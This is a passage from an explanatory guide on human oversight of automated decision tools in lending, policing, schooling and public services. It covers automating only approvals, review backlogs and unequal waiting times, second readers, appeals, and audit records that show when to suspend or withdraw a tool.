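A score near the cut-off shows that a case is borderline, but an extreme score can still be wrong. Someone whose recorded income is missing a zero could easily score under 560, and the software would refuse her without anyone checking her application. The lender could reduce this risk by showing applicants their data before it refuses them.

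### Automating only favourable outcomes

If only approvals were automated, a person would see that refusal before it went out. This is the approach that several new US insurance laws allow, and in the example it makes the fewest errors. But compared with two cut-offs, it takes 500 more staff hours and leads to 100 more defaults, which can hurt borrowers as well as the lender.

An approval isn't always good for the person who gets it. A patient may be worse off if an AI wrongly renews their prescription than if they have to wait for a doctor.

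People whom the software doesn't approve can also be worse off than before. Suppose every mortgage applicant used to wait five days. Now 6,000 get an answer within a minute, and the rest still wait five days. A seller with two equal offers will probably choose the buyer who already has a mortgage, so a buyer can now lose a house because of the same five-day wait.

Applicants whose files need human review may also wait longer. If the lender automates approvals above 660 and refusals under 560 but keeps only enough staff for 2,400 reviews a month, the backlog grows by 100 files a month. After a year, 1,200 people are waiting, which is about two weeks' work. The lender's average waiting time could still look excellent, because most applicants don't wait.

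People in some groups may also end up in the slower queue more often than others. US mortgage software recommended approval less often for Black applicants than for white ones in 2018 and 2019, so automating approvals would probably make Black applicants wait more often. In bail decisions, people who fail a screening for automatic release wait in jail.

The lender should therefore track waiting times for each queue separately and set a deadline for reviews. If a review misses the deadline, the application shouldn't be treated as refused.

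### A second reader and review on request

A second reader can catch mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose two investigators must confirm each of the 100 facial recognition matches from the earlier example. If each accepts 10% of the wrong matches and their mistakes are unrelated, about one of the 96 wrong matches gets through, compared with about ten with one investigator.

In practice the benefit will probably be smaller, because two faces that look alike can fool both investigators. It could almost disappear if the second investigator sees the first one's answer. Requiring two people to agree also makes them more likely to miss a correct match. That requirement may be right for an arrest but wrong for cancer screening, where a hospital might call a patient back if either reader is worried.

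Review on request is cheaper because the institution reviews a decision only when someone asks. But Green points out that people have to ask after the decision has harmed them, and many don't have the knowledge or means to ask.

Reviewing individual appeals can increase the number of errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades that their children deserved. Suppose 100 of 1,000 grades are wrong and 100 families appeal, but only 20 of them have a wrong grade. If reviewers correct 15 of those and wrongly raise 25 of the other 80, 110 grades are now wrong. A school should therefore also use appeals to look for problems in how it grades everyone.

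### Records that show when to change or withdraw a tool

An institution can't tell whether its design works unless it keeps the right records from the start.

| What to record | Warning sign | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides, with reasons and later outcomes | The same missing fact keeps coming up | Add it to the software |
| Overrides by race | Reviewers are harsher on one group at the same score | Investigate, and restrict overrides if necessary |
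| Why staff followed the software when they had doubts | Empty or identical answers | Give staff more time and information |
| Audits of random cases, including automatic ones | Many errors in cases nobody reviewed | Send more of those cases to staff |
| Appeals and reversals | Many reversals involve the same input | Recheck similar cases where nobody appealed |
| Data, software version and cut-offs for each case | Nobody can reproduce a decision | Stop using that version until someone can |

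Green recommends tracking overrides to check for racial disparities. The third row draws on Oswald, who argues that officials should say in their reasons for a decision whether they disagreed with the algorithm and, if so, why they followed it anyway.

The institution should decide in advance which results would make it act. Suppose the lender has an independent underwriter reread 400 random automatic refusals every three months, and decides to suspend automatic refusals if she would clearly reverse more than 7%. In the first audit she would reverse 20, or 5%, so the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. In the next she would reverse 44, or 11%, and the likely range is 8% to 14%. The lender should now send these cases to staff while it finds out what changed.

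Suspending part of a system is often enough if the errors come from a faulty data source or a cut-off in the wrong place. The institution should withdraw the tool if the errors continue after it has tried to fix them and people do better without it. It should also withdraw a tool that keeps underrating one group's needs, or one that the supplier won't let anyone test properly.

The institution could test whether people do better without the tool by having staff decide a small random share of cases without seeing its output. Without this comparison, it may replace a flawed tool with something worse. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a very effective algorithm for finding defective water pipes, under pressure from residents. The people who took over had a far lower hit rate.
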